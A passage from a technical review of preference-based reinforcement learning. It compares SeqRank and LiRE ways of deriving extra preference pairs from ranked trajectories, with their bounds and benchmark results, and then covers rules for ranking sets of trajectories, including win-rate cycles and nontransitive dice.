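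Hwang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct, so their theory covers the cost of dependence but not the spread of errors. Their main result limits the reward model's expected loss on new pairs, R, in terms of its average loss on the training pairs, R̂. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + C √((Δ + 1)/S)

Here S is the total number of training pairs, Δ is the largest number of other pairs on which any one pair depends, and C collects terms that depend on M and δ. More pairs tighten the bound and more dependence loosens it. Separate comparisons have Δ = 0. For the two schemes, the paper gives these limits, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

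- Sequential: Δ ≤ 2 + ln(1 + M/ln(1/(1 − δ)))
- Root: Δ ≤ M(2 − δ) − 3

After T updates of the reward model, with M fixed and δ = 1/T, the gap between R and R̂ shrinks at least as fast as √(ln T/T) for separate pairs and for the root scheme. The rate for the sequential scheme is slightly slower, at √((ln T)²/T). Hwang and colleagues conclude that the root scheme adds pairs without slowing the rate.

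But rates in T don't show the effect of M. In the root scheme, each extra segment adds about two to both the limit on Δ and the number of pairs per update, so the ratio under the square root stays near 1/T however many segments an update contains. With N separate labels per update, the ratio is 1/(NT). Asking more questions in each update therefore does little to tighten the root scheme's bound. The ranking of the two schemes is also less clear than the rates suggest. With ten segments per update, the sequential scheme has the tighter bound for the first tens of thousands of updates. These are worst-case limits, and according to the paper, a tighter one probably exists.

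The other theoretical result is that the loss on the training pairs falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. More pairs allow more steps per label, and Hwang and colleagues argue that this benefit outweighs the worst-case harm from dependence. However, a program could also take more steps by reusing the original labels, so experiments are needed to measure how much the derived pairs help.

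### Simulated tests

The main experiments used simulated labels on five locomotion tasks and six manipulation tasks, with ten runs per task and method. All three ways of choosing questions used the same preference-learning algorithm, Meta-Reward-Net, and the same number of labels. The table shows average returns for locomotion and percentage success rates for manipulation. The last column shows results for an agent trained on the true reward.

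| Task | Labels | Separate pairs | Sequential | Root | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 400 | 862.5 | 883.7 | 907.5 | 957.3 |
| Cheetah Run | 200 | 690.2 | 715.8 | 739.4 | 886.9 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1,000 | 353.5 | 479.5 | 728.8 | 843.3 |
| Humanoid Walk | 40,000 | 114.3 | 141.3 | 163.8 | 272.5 |
| Hopper Hop | 4,000 | 26.2 | 37.3 | 100.1 | 273.5 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 99.3% |
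| Door Open | 10,000 | 77.9% | 77.4% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Drawer Open | 20,000 | 65.3% | 72.0% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 68.4% | 55.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Window Open | 1,000 | 55.9% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 99.9% |
| Hammer | 10,000 | 31.0% | 30.8% | 48.8% | 91.5% |

The root scheme did best on every task. Averaged over tasks, its return in locomotion was 29.0 per cent higher than that of separate pairs, and its success rate in manipulation was 25.0 per cent higher, at 82.1 per cent compared with 65.7 per cent. The sequential scheme gained 10.3 per cent in locomotion but only 1.2 per cent in manipulation, where it did worse than separate pairs on three of the six tasks.

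Quadruped Walk accounts for almost two thirds of the total increase in return behind the locomotion figure. Without it, the gain would be about 13 per cent. Results also varied a lot between runs. On Quadruped Walk, the standard deviation was 274 for the root scheme and 184 for separate pairs. Most of the label budgets are far beyond what one person could supply. On the two tasks with 400 labels or fewer, the root scheme gained 5 and 7 per cent, well within the spread between runs. The two tasks with 1,000 labels showed larger gains.

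The root scheme may succeed partly because it changes which pairs the person sees, and not only because it produces more pairs. Every question includes the best trajectory so far, so the reward model gets more data about good behaviour. The scheme produces at most about 40 per cent more pairs than the sequential scheme, yet its gain in manipulation was about twenty times as large. Training on the root scheme's labels without the derived pairs would separate the two effects, but the main results include no such test.

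### Human labels and a real robot

Hwang and colleagues also tested the schemes with 35 people, who taught a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Five trained the policy and reward model from scratch with 200 labels. In this group, returns were 47.7 per cent higher with the root scheme and 38.6 per cent higher with the sequential scheme than with separate pairs. The other 30 gave 20 labels each to fine-tune models already trained on simulated labels, and both schemes again beat separate pairs.

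Participants preferred the root scheme too, giving it an average satisfaction score of 3.93 on a scale from one to five, compared with 3.00 for the sequential scheme and 2.20 for separate pairs. They found it convenient to compare each new clip with their favourite so far. This benefit comes from seeing a familiar clip again, so it doesn't depend on transitivity.

However, the cheetah task is a weak test of faithfulness. Hwang and colleagues report on their project page that people judged mainly by how far the cheetah had moved. Distance is a single number, so anyone who judges by it alone and reads it correctly will have transitive preferences. The main results also don't include a check of derived pairs against people's direct answers.

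In the last experiment, a UR-5 industrial robot arm had to push a block to a target position. The policy trained for 20,000 steps in simulation, then for 3,000 steps on the real arm, with a new reward model and 800 labels. It succeeded 34.4 per cent of the time with separate pairs, 41.0 per cent with the sequential scheme and 50.5 per cent with the root scheme. The reward model's accuracy rose in the same order, from 75.8 to 80.9 to 84.9 per cent. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of trials behind these rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

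### A later test of the sequential scheme

Choi and colleagues re-ran the sequential scheme, but not the stronger root scheme, in the offline setting. Across eight manipulation tasks with six runs each, the scheme averaged 50 per cent success with 500 simulated labels, compared with 40 per cent for separate pairs. With 1,000 labels, the rates were 54 and 44 per cent. Over half of the gain at 500 labels came from one task, pulling a lever, where success rose from 51 to 96 per cent. With 500 labels on a second collection of recordings, the scheme did better on one task and slightly worse on the other two.

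The measured feedback efficiency was about 2.2, well above the theoretical limit, probably because Choi and colleagues allowed ties. A tie doesn't end a rising or falling run, so runs become longer and yield more derived pairs. Even so, each run had only 2.3 distinct levels of quality on average, and Choi and colleagues' own method, which sorts trajectories into longer lists, did better overall.

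The researchers also tried human labels, with one of them giving 200 for each method on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. With the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the sequential scheme succeeded 41 per cent of the time and separate pairs 38 per cent, a difference well within the spread between runs. The researchers then replaced exp G(σ) in the formula with G(σ) and kept all rewards positive. This raised the sequential scheme to 74 per cent but separate pairs only to 43 per cent. In the simulated lever task, however, the same change shrank the sequential scheme's advantage from 45 percentage points to 4. The benefit of derived pairs therefore depends strongly on how the reward model converts returns into choices, even when the labels come from the same questions.

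## Sorting trajectories into a ranked list of tiers

With SeqRank, the person makes only one comparison for each new trajectory, so many pairs stay undecided. With LiRE (Listwise Reward Estimation), from Choi and colleagues, the person keeps comparing the new trajectory with earlier ones until it has a definite place among all those in its list. The list then gives a preference for every pair in it, but the person sees fewer different trajectories for the same number of labels.

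### Binary insertion

The list consists of tiers in order from worst to best. A tier is a group of trajectories that the person judged equally good. The program starts with one random trajectory and inserts the others one at a time:

1. It draws a new trajectory and picks the tier in the middle of the list.
2. The person compares the new trajectory with a member of that tier and answers better, worse or equal.
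3. If the answer is equal, the new trajectory joins that tier. If it is better, the search continues among the higher tiers, and if it is worse, among the lower ones.
4. If no tiers are left to search, the new trajectory forms a tier of its own at that point in the list.

Every answer except a tie roughly halves the part of the list left to search, like opening a dictionary in the middle to find a word. Suppose the nine trajectories from the running example arrive in the order below, and the person always prefers the higher return.

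| New trajectory | Compared with | Labels so far | List from worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| t4 | none | 0 | t4 |
| t7 | t4 | 1 | t4, t7 |
| t2 | t4 | 2 | t2, t4, t7 |
| t9 | t4, t7 | 4 | t2, t4, t7, t9 |
| t5 | t4, t7 | 6 | t2, t4, t5, t7, t9 |
| t1 | t5, t2 | 8 | t1, t2, t4, t5, t7, t9 |
| t8 | t4, t7, t9 | 11 | t1, t2, t4, t5, t7, t8, t9 |
| t3 | t5, t2, t4 | 14 | t1, t2, t3, t4, t5, t7, t8, t9 |
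| t6 | t4, t7, t5 | 17 | t1, t2, t3, t4, t5, t6, t7, t8, t9 |

Seventeen labels determine the order of all 36 pairs, so 19 of the pairs are derived. This order of arrival takes slightly fewer labels than the average of 18.8 over all orders. The worst case is 21 labels: one for the second trajectory, two each for the third and fourth, three each for the fifth to eighth, and four for the ninth. That is two more than the 19 labels that any method needs to guarantee a full order.

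Adding the kth trajectory to the list takes at most log₂ k labels, rounded up. The number of labels needed to sort M trajectories therefore grows roughly as M log M, and the sorted list yields M(M − 1)/2 pairs. For 100 trajectories, at most 573 labels give 4,950 pairs. Feedback efficiency is then at least 8.6, compared with an average of 1.92 for SeqRank's root scheme. However, sample diversity can fall to 0.17. If the person had labeled 573 separate pairs instead, they would have seen 1,146 trajectories.

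To limit this loss, LiRE can start a new list after a fixed number of labels, Q, which is 100 by default. No label connects two lists, so the program derives no pairs across them. Within a list, each question depends on the previous answer, so people can't label it in parallel, which Choi and colleagues count as a limitation. Several people could still build separate lists at the same time.

### How ties shorten the search

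Most labels in the LiRE experiments came from a scripted teacher, a program that compares the true returns of two segments. Returns could range from 0 to 250, and the teacher labeled two segments equal if their returns differed by less than 12.5. A list built from 100 labels held, on average, about 47 segments in 9.3 tiers, so placing each segment took about two comparisons, as Choi and colleagues note on their project page.

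The measured feedback efficiency of 11.33 depends heavily on these ties. If the teacher had never answered "equal", 100 labels would have placed only about 28 segments and produced 378 pairs, for an efficiency of about 3.8. Ties end searches early, which leaves more labels for placing other segments, and tied pairs also count towards the total.

Ties also require a stronger form of transitivity, in which a must equal c if a equals b and b equals c. Small differences can break this rule. Suppose three segments have returns of 100, 110 and 120. The scripted teacher calls the first two equal and the last two equal, but prefers the third to the first. If the middle segment is already in the list and the other two are compared with it, both join its tier, and the program derives a tie between them that the teacher would reject. Derived pairs can therefore be wrong even when every label is correct.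 A person who can't see small differences would cause the same problem.

### What a list reveals about strength of preference

Choi and colleagues argue that ranked lists contain "second-order preference", or information about the relative strength of preferences. If a list ranks a below b and b below c, then the preference for c over a must be stronger than the preference for c over b. With separate pairs, each trajectory is compared with only one other, so the labels alone don't support this conclusion.

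Three trajectories with returns of 1, 2 and 9 produce the same ranked list as three with returns of 1, 8 and 9, so the list doesn't show whether the middle trajectory is closer to the best or the worst.

Training on all pairs assumes that returns are evenly spaced by rank. If all predicted returns start equal, the first training step moves each one in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the list of nine, that difference is +8 for t9, +6 for t8, 0 for t5 and −8 for t1, so the predicted returns start to spread out evenly by rank. Four separate labels on t1–t2, t3–t4, t5–t6 and t7–t8 raise t2 as much as t8, and only similarities in states and actions across trajectories could help the reward model tell them apart. Even spacing happens to suit the running example, where the hidden returns run from 1 to 9, but it would be misleading for returns of 1, 2 and 9.

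### The linear score function

LiRE also changes the formula that links returns to choices. Its general form is

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = φ(G(σ₁)) / [φ(G(σ₁)) + φ(G(σ₂))]

where φ is the score function. The usual Bradley–Terry formula has φ(x) = exp(x), while LiRE uses φ(x) = x. The probability then depends on the ratio of the two returns, whereas in the usual formula it depends on their difference. For the probabilities to make sense, returns must be positive, so LiRE keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 2.

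Suppose a person compares four segments and prefers each one to the next worse with odds of three to one. Returns of 0, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3 fit these odds under the exponential function, and returns of 1, 3, 9 and 27 fit them under the linear function. Both sets give the same probability for every pair, but most of the range in the linear returns lies between the best two segments. Choi and colleagues suggest that this helps the policy distinguish the best behaviour from behaviour that is merely good.

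*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that the Bradley–Terry formula isn't necessary for language models, because a reward model only needs to preserve the correct order. For an agent that adds up rewards over time, the spacing between rewards also matters. For example, one policy might produce the second-best segment twice, while another produces the best segment once and the worst once. The first policy has the higher return under the exponential function (4.4 to 3.3), but the second has the higher return under the linear function (28 to 18). The labels on single segments don't show which policy the person would prefer.

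### Results on Meta-World

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE mainly on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. They made new recordings because offline algorithms can do well on D4RL, an older, widely used collection, even when they train on wrong rewards. To check that the new recordings didn't have this problem, they trained policies on all-zero, random or reversed rewards. These did much worse than policies trained on the true reward.

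The table shows success rates, in percent, for five of the eight tasks and the average across all eight, with six runs per task. The separate pairs used the usual exponential function.

| Task | Separate pairs, 500 labels | LiRE, 500 labels | Separate pairs, 1,000 labels | LiRE, 1,000 labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 9.6 | 67.2 | 9.3 | 83.1 | 88.3 |
| Button Press Topdown Wall | 0.1 | 79.1 | 0.6 | 81.5 | 56.3 |
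| Box Close | 10.3 | 51.5 | 17.1 | 89.1 | 93.4 |
| Sweep Into | 24.8 | 49.1 | 26.1 | 57.7 | 78.8 |
| Sweep | 79.8 | 77.5 | 90.8 | 75.9 | 98.3 |
| Average of all eight | 40.4 | 74.8 | 43.8 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

On both button tasks and Sweep Into, 500 labels on separate pairs did no better than a reward of zero everywhere, which gave 12.1, 1.7 and 24.7 per cent. With 200 labels, LiRE averaged 66 per cent over the eight tasks, well above what separate pairs averaged with 1,000 labels.

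LiRE lost on Sweep, more clearly with 1,000 labels than with 500. With 500 labels, a method that selects the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most reached 94.1 per cent. These figures are averages over the last five policies of each run. According to Choi and colleagues, LiRE's best policy during training was competitive.

LiRE's results were less consistent on a second collection, which mixes recordings of expert, random and partly random policies. With 500 labels, LiRE raised success at hammering from 5.7 to 50.2 per cent. On Box Close it reached only 25.3 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent for a method that learns a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model.

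### Separating the list from the score function

The main comparison changes the labels and the score function at the same time. Choi and colleagues also tested each change alone with 500 labels. These are the averages over the eight Meta-World tasks:

| | Exponential function | Linear function |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 |
| Ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 |

Lists add about 5 percentage points over separate pairs with the exponential function and 21 with the linear one. Almost all of the 21-point gain comes from four tasks: the two button tasks, Box Close and pulling a lever. On the other four, lists and separate pairs did about equally well with the linear function. The linear function didn't help two other methods, so it isn't a general improvement.

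Ranked lists and separate pairs also received different amounts of training, which complicates the comparison. The reward models trained for 300 passes through their pairs in batches of 512, which meant 300 updates for 500 separate labels and about 3,600 for the roughly 5,700 pairs from ranked lists. When Choi and colleagues extended training to 5,000 passes, separate pairs received about 5,000 updates, and their result with the exponential function rose to 56.7 per cent. That is higher than the 45.9 per cent that ranked lists achieved with the same function after 300 passes.

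Some of the lists' advantage in the shorter runs may therefore come from extra updates. Lists also improved with longer training, to 74.6 per cent with the exponential function and 81.0 per cent with the linear one. The paper prints identical figures for the two button tasks in the last case, so one may be a copying error. Lists were still ahead, but they again had about 12 times as many updates. The experiments don't show how large the gap would be if both methods had the same number.

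### Long lists, short lists and SeqRank

A comparison with SeqRank's sequential scheme is fairer in one respect, because both methods used the linear function.

| | SeqRank, sequential | LiRE |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers per list | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Feedback efficiency | 2.20 | 11.33 |
| Sample diversity | 1.002 | 0.474 |
| Average success, 500 labels | 61.8% | 74.8% |
| Average success, 1,000 labels | 67.5% | 82.9% |

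The person sees less than half as many segments with LiRE as with SeqRank, yet LiRE's policies do better on average. Sweep is again an exception, with SeqRank scoring 94.3 per cent and LiRE 75.9 per cent with 1,000 labels. LiRE also had higher returns than SeqRank on all three simulated locomotion tasks, for example 822 against 699 for a walking robot. The comparison leaves out SeqRank's stronger root scheme.

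The number of labels per list shows the same trade-off within LiRE. With 500 labels in total, Choi and colleagues compared a single list with many short ones:

| Labels per list (Q) | Button Press Topdown | Lever Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 (default) | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 (one list) | 77.7% | 99.3% |

The single list did best on both tasks, but building a long list takes unusually few labels with the scripted teacher. The teacher treats differences below 12.5 as ties, so only about 20 tiers fit into the range of returns, and each search should take at most about five labels however many segments the list contains. With a person who could tell every pair apart, searches would keep getting longer as the list grew.

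### Fine distinctions, random errors and a human test

Ties reduce the number of labels needed, but too many of them remove the list's advantage. When Choi and colleagues lowered the threshold for a tie, so that the teacher made finer distinctions, LiRE improved. When they raised it to 25, on Button Press Topdown LiRE did about as well as separate pairs with the linear function. The method therefore needs a teacher who can see fairly small differences between clips.

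The researchers also had the teacher answer wrongly at rates of up to 30 per cent. LiRE's success rate fell less than that of separate pairs with the linear function. On Lever Pull, LiRE with 30 per cent errors did better than separate pairs with none. This is encouraging because one wrong answer can make LiRE rank a trajectory wrongly against many others.

However, these errors were random flips, equally likely on easy and hard pairs, so they don't test the effect of people making most of their mistakes on close pairs. Binary insertion asks about many close pairs because the search narrows towards the new trajectory's neighbours. Any method that relies only on transitivity has to ask about every pair of neighbours, since no other labels can determine their order. In the running example, neighbours make up 8 of the 17 questions but only 8 of all 36 pairs. A person who answers as the Bradley–Terry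 model predicts would get about 17 per cent of the questions wrong on average, compared with 9 per cent of all pairs.

The only human labels came from one of the researchers, who labelled the button-pressing task mentioned earlier. With these labels, LiRE succeeded 78 per cent of the time with the exponential function and 91 per cent with the linear one, while SeqRank reached 74 per cent at best and separate pairs 43 per cent. The gain is large, but it comes from one annotator who helped to design the method and from a task with an obvious goal. Choi and colleagues measured whether the robot pressed the button, but didn't report how often the derived pairs matched the annotator's direct answers.

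### Training on pairs or on whole rankings

LiRE splits its lists into pairs before training, but a program can also fit the ranking as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The person picks the best of all K segments, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂ ≻ … ≻ σ_K) = Π exp G(σ_k) / [exp G(σ_k) + … + exp G(σ_K)]

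The product Π runs over k from 1 to K. For three segments with returns of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the correct ranking is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two segments, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. *HALO* (2025) applies this model to robot navigation and learns the reward function from ranked lists of possible actions, which avoids a separate comparison for every pair.

Choi and colleagues tried a simplified version that only considers which segment comes first. It gives each tier a target score, with equal gaps between tiers, and trains on ten segments at a time. With 500 labels, its success rate averaged 67.0 per cent, compared with 74.8 per cent for pairs. Success fell from 79.1 to 17.7 per cent on Button Press Topdown Wall but rose from 77.5 to 99.5 per cent on Sweep. LiRE's weakness on Sweep therefore doesn't seem to come from a lack of information in the lists.

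In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) compared the two kinds of training with a different judge, a vision-language model that ranked three, four or five images of a simulated robot in each answer. They either fitted each ranking with the Plackett–Luce model or split it into pairs. Each method got four answers per training round. The table gives the range of average success rates across list lengths and, in the last column, across two methods that compare images two at a time.

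| Task | Plackett–Luce | Rankings split into pairs | Images compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 74–86% | 83–89% | 89–92% |
| Door Close | 40–54% | 44–52% | 39% |
| Button Press | 22–41% | 7–45% | 28–38% |

A ranking of five images contains ten pairs, so lists gave up to ten times as many pairs per answer. They still had no consistent advantage. The results were noisy, with only five runs per method, and none of the nine direct comparisons between Plackett–Luce and split rankings was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

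The study suggests that extra pairs alone are not enough, though it is not a direct test of LiRE because its lists were much shorter and the judge ranked all the images at once. In a smaller test on Drawer Open, Katkuri and colleagues used a single ranking of three images per round, which contains three pairs. Success was 49 per cent with Plackett–Luce and 55 per cent with split rankings, compared with 89 per cent for four separate pairs per round. The number of pairs was similar, but the separate pairs covered up to eight images instead of three, so the rankings' lower sample diversity may have contributed. However, the difference between Plackett–Luce and separate pairs was not statistically significant.

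### Ranked lists with ten labels

An independent comparison supports LiRE with even fewer labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave each method ten labels per task, nearly all from a scripted teacher. On four Meta-World tasks, LiRE averaged 64.0 per cent success, compared with 31.0 per cent for ordinary training on separate pairs. The main results don't separate the effect of the ranked list from that of LiRE's score function.

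Luu and colleagues' own method did slightly better, at 67.6 per cent. It uses a pretrained video model to match unlabelled segments with labelled ones, then transfers the preferences to pairs that look similar. By relying on visual similarity rather than transitivity, it can produce tens of thousands of extra pairs from ten labels. LiRE did equally well at opening a door and better on Sweep Into, but much worse at sliding a plate, with 38.0 per cent against 57.6.

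Only one task, making a simulated one-legged robot hop forward, used human labels. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, LiRE scored 52.1, separate pairs 36.5 and the video method 91.1. This task comes from D4RL, so a high score is weaker evidence of a good reward model. Luu and colleagues consider LiRE and the video method compatible, because a person could sort a few segments into a list and the video model could extend the list's preferences to unlabelled segments.

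These results still lack theoretical guarantees. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) proves a limit on the number of labels its offline method needs to find a nearly optimal policy. The proof assumes independently drawn pairs, so it doesn't cover pairs from a ranked list, which share trajectories and have labels that depend on one another.

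## From an ordering of trajectories to an ordering of sets

As the comparison of {t1, t9} with {t4, t5} showed, ranking sets takes a rule beyond the ranking of their members. Sensible rules also disagree about these three sets from the running example:

- A = {t2, t4, t9}
- B = {t1, t6, t8}
- C = {t3, t5, t7}

### Rules for comparing sets

| Rule | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
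| Mean return | A number for every trajectory | Which set earns more on average? |
| Cross-pair win rate | A preference for each pair with one member from each set | Which set usually wins if each supplies one random trajectory? |
| Pooled rank sum | One ranking of the members of all the sets | Which set stands higher in the whole pool? |
| Best member | The order of the sets' best members | Which set offers the best trajectory to someone who can choose? |
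| Worst member | The order of the sets' worst members | Which set has the less bad worst case? |
| Dominance | One ranking of all the members | Is one set better however large the gaps between trajectories are? |

The cross-pair win rate of A against B is

W(A, B) = (1 / (|A| · |B|)) Σ s(a, b)

The sum runs over all pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B, and |A| is the number of members of A. The score s(a, b) is 1 if the person prefers a, 0 if the person prefers b, and ½ for a tie. Statisticians call this quantity the Mann–Whitney effect, which *Nonparametric MANOVA in Mann-Whitney effects* (2017) traces to a 1947 paper by Mann and Whitney.

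Only the mean needs the trajectories' returns as well as their order. If t9 had a return of 12 instead of 9, the order of the trajectories would stay the same, but A's mean would rise from 5 to 6 and A would come first. If t9 had a return of 8.5, A's mean would be 4.83 and A would come last. A reward model can supply these returns, but as the LiRE experiments showed, the gaps between them depend on the formula that links returns to choices.

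Dominance avoids this problem by deciding only the clear cases. In its strictest form, every member of one set must be better than every member of the other. Endriss (2011) calls this the Kelly principle in the lecture slides *Ranking Sets of Objects*. A weaker form lines up two sets of equal size from worst to best and compares them place by place. The better set must be ahead in at least one place and behind in none. The statistics blog notstatschat (2025) gives the general version of this condition and treats all other pairs of groups as incomparable when only the order is known. When the condition holds, the other rules never contradict it, because the dominant set has the higher mean on any scale that preserves the order, wins at least half of the cross pairs, and has a best and a worst member at least as good as the other set's.

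However, dominance often leaves two sets unranked. If two sets of m trajectories are drawn at random from the same pool, one dominates the other with probability 2/(m + 1), which is 50 per cent for sets of three and 18 per cent for sets of ten. None of A, B and C dominates another. For example, A's worst member is better than B's, but A's middle member is worse than B's.

The other rules give these results:

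| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 5 | 5 | 5 | Three-way tie |
| Pooled rank sum | 15 | 15 | 15 | Three-way tie |
| Best member | t9 | t8 | t7 | A, B, C |
| Worst member | t2 | t1 | t3 | C, A, B |
| Cross-pair win rate | beats B, 5 of 9 | beats C, 5 of 9 | beats A, 5 of 9 | Cycle |

### Why the win rate goes in a circle

A wins five of its nine pairs against B, because t9 wins all three of its pairs and t2 and t4 each beat t1. B wins five of nine against C, because t8 wins three pairs and t6 wins two. C wins five of nine against A, because t5 and t7 each beat both t2 and t4, and t3 beats t2. The sets therefore form a cycle, although the person's preferences between trajectories are transitive.

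This happens because a win counts the same whatever its margin. The difference between two mean returns is the average margin over all cross pairs. Margins add up, so the lead of t9 over t6 plus the lead of t6 over t5 equals the lead of t9 over t5. If A had a higher mean than B, and B a higher mean than C, A would therefore have a higher mean than C. Wins don't add up this way. A's five wins over B have margins of 1, 1, 3, 3 and 8, and B's four wins over A have margins of 2, 4, 4 and 6. Both lists total 16, so the means tie, but A has one more win.

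notstatschat (2013) makes a broader objection to methods that count wins. When a medical treatment helps some people and harms others, its value depends on how much it helps and harms them as well as on how many people are in each group. Counting wins settles that trade-off implicitly, and settles it differently for each opponent. To rule out cycles, a method has to reduce each set to one number that doesn't depend on the opponent. For a finite collection of sets this is obvious, since the places in any cycle-free order can serve as the numbers. Lumley and Gillen (2015), in *Characterising transitive two-sample tests*, extended the principle to statistical tests in general.

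The pooled rank sum is such a number, as long as the pool stays fixed. With the worst trajectory at rank 1, the rank sum of a set of m trajectories is m(m + 1)/2 plus the number of wins its trajectories have over those in the other sets. For A, this is 6 + 5 + 4 = 15. In effect, the rule adds up each set's wins, so A's narrow loss to C cancels its narrow win over B. *Success-Odds* (2020) gives an example with three six-sided dice. Each beats the next with a win rate of 0.57, but all three tie when compared with a mixture of the three.

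If the pool contains only two sets, the rank sum and the number of cross-pair wins differ by a constant, as *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes, so both measures put sets of equal size in the same order. With more sets, the order of A and B by rank sum can depend on what else is in the pool, a weakness that notstatschat (2023) also demonstrates with dice. If C gains a fourth trajectory with a return of 5.5, the rank sums become 16 for A and 17 for B, so B moves ahead, although A still beats B in five of nine pairs.

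### How large and how common cycles can be

Drawing one random trajectory from each of two sets and comparing their returns is the same as rolling two dice whose faces carry those returns. Mathematicians have studied such dice since the 1950s. *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, 2020) describes another split of the numbers 1 to 9, into {1, 5, 9}, {2, 6, 7} and {3, 4, 8}, with the same win rate of 5/9. These sets are the columns of the classic three-by-three magic square, and A, B and C are its rows. The four Efron dice, named after the statistician Bradley Efron, form a stronger cycle in which each die beats the next with probability 2/3.

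There is a limit to how strong a cycle can be. In any cycle of n sets, at least one of the win rates is no higher than

π_n = 1 − 1 / (4 cos²(π/(n + 2)))

This gives 0.618 for three sets and 0.667 for four, and it approaches but never reaches 0.75 as n grows. Rooney (2025) proved in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice* that every fraction above one half and up to the limit occurs in some cycle with equal win rates. Because the limit is always below 0.75, someone who prefers one set to another only when it wins at least 75 per cent of the cross pairs will never get a cycle.

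In the 1960s, Stanisław Trybula found a condition, restated by Vuksanovic and Hildebrand, on how two win rates limit a third. If one set beats a second in 75 per cent of pairs, and the second beats a third at the same rate, then the first beats the third in at least 56 per cent. If both win rates are 5/9, the guaranteed minimum drops to 20 per cent, so the third set could beat the first in 80 per cent of pairs. Using transitivity to infer preferences between sets that people weren't asked to compare is safe when the wins are clear, but can be badly wrong when they are narrow.

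Cycles exist for every set size of three or more, according to a theorem that *Cycles and Symmetries of Non-Transitive Dice with Minimal and Uniform Winning Advantages* (2026) credits to Schaefer and Schweig. Three sets of two can't form a cycle, because any two of them have four cross pairs, so a majority is at least 75 per cent.

Cycles are common among sets with the same mean. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) counted them for six-sided dice with faces from 1 to 6 and a total of 21. Of the 2,333 groups of three dice without a tied comparison, 577 formed a cycle. This is about one in four, the share expected if a fair coin decided each comparison. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022) proves a similar result for dice with many sides and equal totals. For such dice, if one beats a second and the second beats a third, the chance that the first beats the third is still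 about one half. Cycles are less of a concern for sets with clearly different means, because one set usually wins most of the cross pairs.

### How many labels a win rate takes

For large sets, a person doesn't need to judge every cross pair. A program can draw one random trajectory from each set, ask the person which is better, and repeat this n times with fresh draws. The share of wins is an estimate Ŵ of the true win rate W. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent values between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a large error:

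P(|Ŵ − W| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.1 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln 40 / 0.02 ≈ 184.4, so at least 185 labels are needed.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the sets. Two sets of 100 trajectories have 10,000 cross pairs and two sets of 1,000 have a million, but 185 labels are enough for either. Sorting the 200 trajectories of the smaller sets by binary insertion could take up to 1,345 labels. Sampling also doesn't rely on transitivity, because each label directly compares the two trajectories in a cross pair. But the draws must be random, so labels on a few favourite clips from each set aren't a fair sample, however many there are.

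An error of 0.1 is too large when the sets are close, because distinguishing a win rate from one half requires an error smaller than the gap between them. Halving that gap quadruples the number of labels needed, as it does with win counts for single trajectories.

| True win rate | Gap from one half | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 185 |
| 55.6% (5 of 9) | 0.056 | 598 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 4,612 |
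| 51% | 0.01 | 18,445 |

Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible win rate. A normal approximation roughly halves the number of labels needed. With 50 labels, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 0.19, so a set that wins 65 per cent of the sampled pairs may not really be ahead.

Inconsistent answers can make the gap much smaller. If the person answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, A's member wins only 50.3 per cent of random pairs against B, compared with 55.6 per cent for a person who never errs. Several of A's wins are narrow, so the person often gets them wrong. By the same inequality, detecting this lead would take almost 250,000 labels. The cycle still remains, because B beats C and C beats A, each in 53.0 per cent of pairs. When a lead is small enough, it makes more sense to call the two sets equal than to keep asking.

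### The Kannai–Peleg theorem

Since different rules give different answers, a natural next step is to write down what a good rule should do and look for one that does it. Economists call this problem "ranking sets of objects". Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, distinguish three meanings that a set can have. For someone who prefers x to y, the meaning determines how {x} compares with {x, y}:

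- If the person will get one member but can't control which, {x} is better, because {x, y} might yield y.
- If the person can choose a member, the two sets are equally good.
- If the person will get all the members, {x, y} may be better, because it adds y to x.

For recordings of a robot, these correspond to a robot that will behave in one of several ways, a library from which someone picks a demonstration, and a list of jobs that the robot will do one after another. Most of the theory deals with the uncertain case. Two requirements seem hard to reject there:

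- **The Gärdenfors principle:** adding a trajectory that is better than every member improves a set, and adding one that is worse than every member makes it worse. Many papers call this principle "dominance", but it differs from the dominance rule above.
- **Independence:** if one set is better than another, adding the same new trajectory to both doesn't reverse the preference, though it may produce a tie.

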